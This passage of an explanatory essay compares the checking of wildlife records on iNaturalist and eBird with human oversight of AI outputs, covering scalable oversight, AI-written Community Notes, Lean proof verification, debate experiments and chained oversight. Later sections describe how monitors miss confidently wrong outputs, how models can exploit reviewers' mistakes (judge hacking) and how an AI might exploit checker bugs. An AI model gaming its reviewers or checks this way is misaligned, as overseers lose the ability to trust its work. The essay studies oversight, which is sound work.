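iNaturalist receives about 6 million records a month. If each had one photo, the detector in the first row would produce about 65,000 flags, and nearly 60,000 of them would question an honest observer's picture. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 5,400 hours a month. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one real photo in 1,100.

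Volunteers would also struggle to tell whether a flag is correct by looking at the image. The researchers in Luo's test did no better than guessing on altered images, so a second look at the same picture may not help. The platform could instead automatically ask observers for the original file or a second photo. That would save identifiers' time but would still bother tens of thousands of honest people a month, some of whom would have nothing else to send.

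Running the detector only on records that could change a range map would be more practical. If 5% of the images in that group were fake, 83% of the flags would be correct (last row). This approach would miss fakes of common species, but that is a reasonable trade-off for keeping the number of false alarms manageable.

Contributors might also object to more AI on the site. When iNaturalist announced in 2025 that it had a grant from Google to develop generative AI tools, some users said they would delete their accounts, Scientific American reports. iNaturalist apologised for communicating poorly and promised not to keep the resulting demonstration if it harmed data quality. A detector that removes AI images would probably be more popular, though perhaps not with people whose photos it flagged.

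### Specimens, DNA and a second observer

For the few records that matter most, researchers can ask for evidence that doesn't depend on a photo. A participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* points out that botanists have always ranked photographs below pressed specimens. A specimen lets experts examine features the photographer missed, and DNA can separate species that look identical. Either can correct a misidentified or altered record, and both are harder to fake than a photo.

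Specimens can still mislead. Ryan recounts the case of the Charlton brimstone, a yellow butterfly with blue spots that a London chemist described in the early 1700s. Carl Linnaeus, who founded the modern system of naming species, included it in a 1763 work. The fake fooled naturalists for decades, until the insect specialist Johann Christian Fabricius examined the specimen and found that someone had painted the spots on an ordinary brimstone. He could discover this because the specimen still existed.

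A genuine specimen doesn't prove where the organism lived, either. The collector can write a false location on the label, and the botanist on Rum planted real plants. DNA from a leaf has the same weakness, and samples can also be mixed up.

These methods cost too much to use routinely. Collecting a specimen often means killing the animal, and some places prohibit sampling. A bird that stays for only an hour may leave nothing to collect. If platforms demanded physical evidence for every surprising record, they would reject many true ones.

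For a bird or plant that stays in place, the best option is often for a second observer to visit the site, find it and take their own photos. This tests whether the first encounter could have happened as well as what the species is. The second observer has to be independent, since a faker can run two accounts. If the second observer finds nothing, the first may still have been right, because the animal may have moved.

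### Measuring the miss rate with planted tests

None of these remedies has been measured for its effect on the share of fakes that wildlife platforms accept. Planted tests could measure that effect. When a user proposed such a test for iNaturalist in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, another participant liked the idea but thought it might be hard to coordinate.

A useful test would include several kinds of false record: AI-generated pictures of common species, AI-generated pictures of rare ones, and real photos altered with their owners' permission. It would also need unaltered photos uploaded from similar accounts, because identifiers who flagged 20% of the fakes and 20% of the real photos would not be telling them apart.

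Before the test, staff would make a private list of the planted records and program the site to leave them out of every download, the weekly export to GBIF, and the images used to train software. Deleting the records afterwards would not remove them from downloads that researchers had already saved. The organisers would calculate the miss rate after fixed periods, such as a week, a month and a year.

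Any count of fakes should separate those people had questioned from those nobody had opened. A fake record that stays at "Needs ID" because it shows an obscure fly has neither fooled anyone nor been caught. The team that audited eBird couldn't make this distinction, but the platform's own staff could by checking the review history.

The number of records needed is fairly small. For a measured rate p and n planted records, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

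margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If half of 100 fakes reached Research Grade, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. With 400 fakes, it would be about 5 points. If two people spent 30 seconds on each of 400 records, the test would take less than seven hours of volunteers' time, though arguments over suspicious records could add more.

The results would also help interpret the roughly 1,400 AI flags on iNaturalist. If people flagged 5% of the planted fakes, the existing flags would suggest about 28,000 AI images on the site. This assumes that the planted images were as noticeable as other AI images and that all the existing flags were correct.

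A single test would soon go out of date as image generators improve, so platforms would need to repeat it, perhaps every few months. They could also test before and after introducing a remedy. If the share of altered photos that went undetected fell from 60% to 40% after iNaturalist started checking C2PA data, and real photos were wrongly flagged no more often than before, the check would probably be worth keeping. Some of the planted files would need to have their C2PA data removed, or the test would overstate how well the check works.

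Planted tests deceive volunteers, who already have too much to do. The platform could announce that it will run tests during the year, let identifiers opt out, and reveal the planted records afterwards. The announcement would probably make identifiers more alert, so the first results might understate the usual miss rate. It could also make them suspicious of newcomers, which is another reason to track how many real photos identifiers flag. On eBird, the filters' response to invented common birds is already known, so a test there should concentrate on records the filters flag and vary the notes and photos that reviewers receive.

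## What the evidence shows about human oversight of AI outputs

Companies that build AI systems also rely on people to judge outputs they can't fully check. Suppose a company gives a rater ten minutes to pick the better of two AI-written summaries of a 300-page safety report. The rater can see which summary is clearer but doesn't have time to discover that it leaves out a failed test on page 212. If the company trains its model on thousands of such choices, the model learns to write summaries that look right to someone who hasn't read the report.

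In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In their experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it, so a person can add something without being better than the model.

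### What carries over from wildlife records

Identifiers on iNaturalist can agree on the right species without knowing whether the observer encountered the organism. Similarly, raters who haven't opened the safety report being summarized can prefer the same summary because it reads well, and all miss the same omission. In both cases, what the reviewers can see limits what their agreement shows. This matters less for work they can test, such as a short program they can run.

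eBird's filter resembles an automatic monitor that passes ordinary AI outputs and sends the unusual ones to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes such a system for checking facts. An AI model judged the examples it was confident about and left the rest to human raters, who received 280 examples at a confidence threshold of 0.62. This saves a lot of work, but nobody looks at the cases where the model is confident and wrong, just as eBird accepted every invented record that fit its filters.

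Any monitor that looks only for unusual outputs has the same weakness. AI developers can address it by having people review a random sample of the outputs that passed. If one in 1,000 of those is bad, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, and a reviewer with enough time can compare each summary with its report. Random sampling would help eBird less, because a reviewer who drew a Barn Swallow record would usually have nothing to compare it with.

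### Volunteers who rate AI-written notes

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, is a direct example of volunteers checking AI work. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if enough raters with different points of view find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also written notes, but people still rate them.

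The rule differs from a majority vote. Software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and then looks for the values that best fit everyone's past ratings:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software uses each rater's past ratings to calculate a number for their viewpoint, which mostly matches their political leaning. If only left-leaning raters like a note, the software attributes their ratings to the note's slant, and its helpfulness score stays low however many of them there are. The score rises when raters on both sides like the note, because slant can't explain their agreement, and the note appears once its score passes a threshold. The software also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, so in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

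This rule makes it harder for like-minded people to approve each other's notes. iNaturalist's formula has no such safeguard. But the rule corrects only for disagreements it can detect, so it doesn't help when two raters with opposite politics both trust a link without opening it.

Three evaluations compare how often AI-written and human-written notes reached the public. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all notes over seven months. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares 1,614 notes from an AI writer they built with human notes on the same posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) compares a newer type of note, which AI and volunteers write together, with AI-written and human-written notes.

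| Evaluation | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Li and Bakker found the opposite mainly because of timing. AI writers can work on a post only after enough users have flagged it. On posts that had both kinds of note, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI note arrived. The AI notes therefore collected fewer ratings (a median of 22 versus 51). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18). The other two evaluations don't compare notes on the same posts, so part of the AI writers' lead in them may come from working on posts that users had already found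 suspicious.

Raters said AI notes weren't needed in 37% of their unfavourable or lukewarm ratings, compared with 26% for human notes. Li and Bakker's program often took jokes and opinions literally and corrected them.

All these figures measure whether raters found a note helpful, not whether it was true. An earlier study found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it dates from 2024, before AI programs could write notes. Li and Bakker found that their program cited more reputable sources than people did. But a reputable source may not support what the note says, a problem Wiki Education found in AI-written articles.

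### The shortage of raters

Most notes, whether written by people or AI, never get enough ratings for a verdict. R Street Institute calculated that volunteers cast 304 ratings for every AI note that reached the public and 908 for every human one. Given the shares in the table, that is about 55 ratings per AI note written and 81 per human note written. Each AI note that reached the public therefore took about a third as much of volunteers' time as each human one, mostly because AI notes were twice as likely to reach the public.

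Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* how Community Notes tries to save raters' time. They work for the company that runs it and built its largest AI writer. In June 2026 that AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of the ratings. It deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three.

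Each AI writer also has a daily quota based on its score, which is the number of notes raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by the total. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a score of 20% allows 500. arXiv, by contrast, limits everyone to two papers a month. On iNaturalist, a quota based on results would have the same weakness as a trust score, since undetected fakes would raise it.

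The company's AI writer also uses a filter to choose which posts to work on, and Miller and colleagues published figures on the posts it discards. In the largest feed, the filter discarded 83% of posts. Before filtering, the feed included 73.4% of the posts for which people had written a helpful note, and afterwards it included 55.8%. The filter therefore removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed that deserved a note by that standard. That loss may be acceptable given how much work the filter saves, and people can still write notes on the discarded posts.

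Asking more of each volunteer has worked less well. In the system De and colleagues studied, AI drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and AI revises it. The revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8% reached the public. The median note had five raters, compared with 23 for a human-written note, and only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Participants were mostly experienced raters, with an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for those who rated other notes. Like identification on iNaturalist, this work depends heavily on a small group of committed volunteers.

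Volunteers are also slow to correct posts. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier research showing that notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. AI writers have helped increase the number of notes shown each day by 86% in about a year, but even notes that are drafted faster can't be shown until raters have assessed them.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The company's own program learns from what raters found helpful. This should improve its notes if raters can recognise a good correction, but if they can't tell a well-written false note from a true one, the training will reward both.

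### What a computer can check in a proof

Mathematicians can oversee some work that is too long for anyone to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day.

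Trust was already a problem in mathematics before AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can personally check every result. Lean reduces this problem with a small program, called the kernel, that tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same test whether a person or an AI wrote the step.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they established:

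1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

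Computers did most of the work in the last three steps. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the checking programs accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. People still had to check that the formal statement matched what mathematicians meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both above 3 and below 3, no numbers would meet the condition, and Lean would accept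 a trivial proof of a statement that looked impressive.

How much people have to check therefore depends more on the length of the statement than on the length of the proof. Mathlib already contained everything needed to state the Riemann hypothesis, but other statements are much harder to check. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The statement of a recently formalised theorem about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

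The checking programs can also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents became very good at finding them in 2026. Breitner (2026) describes a worry in *Riemann con leche* that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, but had not seen one try unless asked to.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that its method can't accept a false theorem. Breitner then used AI to translate that checker into another programming language, so that a fault in the tools behind one version would be unlikely to affect the other. Two identifiers looking at the same convincing photo have no similar protection against making the same mistake.

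### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 were harder to check. About 45% came with some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 that somebody has to read. If each took a specialist two days, reading them all would take about 800 working days. OpenAI has retracted three manuscripts, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

Having code doesn't guarantee that a manuscript's main theorem has been checked either. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. By mid-November, nobody had systematically applied the four checks to the whole collection, though Xena reports no reason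 to expect any to fail.

The labels "comes with Lean code" and "Research Grade" are useful to readers who know which check each one represents. Treating the first as a guarantee is a mistake, as is treating the second as proof that an encounter happened.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people can oversee an enormous piece of work if they can understand a short claim and leave the steps to a machine. "A Fox Sparrow was here on May 9" is an even shorter claim, but no program can derive it from a photo. The summary of the safety report falls between these two cases. Software could confirm that every quotation appears in the report, but a person would still have to decide whether the failed test was important enough to include.

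### Can people judge a debate between stronger models?

Many answers can't be formally proved, so researchers are testing other ways to check them. In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't spot a false argument alone can do so when the other copy points out the flaw.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps judges correct their beliefs. The judges were 507 people and several AI models, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions came from ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. The researchers made sure about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who believed that supersonic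 passenger aircraft had never existed might read a debate about US policy towards them in the 1970s. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one, while the judge asked questions.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
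| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate improved people's accuracy but didn't make them reliable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The percentages for individual judges are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% could still be no better than guessing. The drop was significant for Gemma but not for Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

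The best human results came from votes weighted by each person's confidence. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. This fits the concern about identifiers who can see each other's answers. Among panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring agreement reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference, but discussion helped panels of seven that mixed different models. Adding copies of the same reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for using different reviewers.

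People's confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Keeping only the judgements in which people rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%. But only 28% of judgements met that threshold, so a developer would need another way to decide the rest.

A single persuasive adviser can make people's judgments less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser disagreed with them. Debate gave better results than a single adviser in that experiment too.

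### Oversight in several steps

If people can't judge the strongest model directly, they might judge a weaker one, which would judge a stronger one, and so on. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied when such a chain works. The study treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model, and gives each an Elo score, the type of rating that chess players have. It measured how these scores change with general ability in four games: Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. The standard Elo formula turns a difference in scores into a chance of winning:

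overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((model's score − overseer's score) / 400))

In a hypothetical example, a model's general ability is rated 400 points above a person's, but the task gives any overseer a 400-point advantage, perhaps because errors are easier to find than to hide. The person then has an even chance of overseeing the model successfully. Adding models of intermediate ability makes each step easier, but the number of steps matters because every one has to succeed.

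| Steps | Ability gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

Two steps work best here. Without the overseer's advantage, adding a second step would lower the success rate from 9% to 6%. The calculation also assumes that failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely, which is doubtful if similar models share the same blind spots. Another reason for caution is that most of the AI judges Carro and colleagues tested gained little or nothing from debates between stronger models.

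### Where the comparison with wildlife records fails

Most naturalists are honest, and iNaturalist's low error rates come largely from people trying to identify species correctly. Those rates don't measure how well reviewers would do against a model that has learned to exploit reviewers' mistakes. This exploitation, which researchers call judge hacking, can happen without any intention to deceive if training rewards whatever reviewers approve. A birdwatcher who invents records gets far less practice at passing review than such a model. The eBird audit is a closer comparison than the accuracy experiments, but it didn't involve revising the invented records thousands of times to find out what reviewers would accept.

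A model can also repeat an error far more often than a person can. An identifier who confuses two species of fly affects only the records they check. A model that answers 10 million questions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong gives 1,000 wrong answers a day, possibly all wrong in the same way. That repetition can make the error easier to find, and a developer who corrects the model can prevent the error wherever the model is used.

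Developers can pay specialists to spend a whole day on one answer, while volunteer communities depend on people's spare time. But paying people doesn't help if nobody has the ability the task requires. Carro and colleagues recruited judges through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and those judges were wrong about two times in five even after a debate.

A developer can also run a model again, whereas a bird sighting happens only once. Carro and colleagues repeated each debate with the arguments in the opposite order, in case judges favoured whichever came first. A company could ask for the safety summary 100 times and count how often it leaves out the failed test.

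Developers can look inside a model and change it. In some tests, Carro and colleagues altered the internal activity of open models to give them true or false beliefs about a topic, then measured how the debates affected them. Reviewers can't do this with an observer whose account they doubt. Testing reviewers with known errors is also easier with AI, because a company can add the errors to its raters' work without putting false records into a public scientific database.
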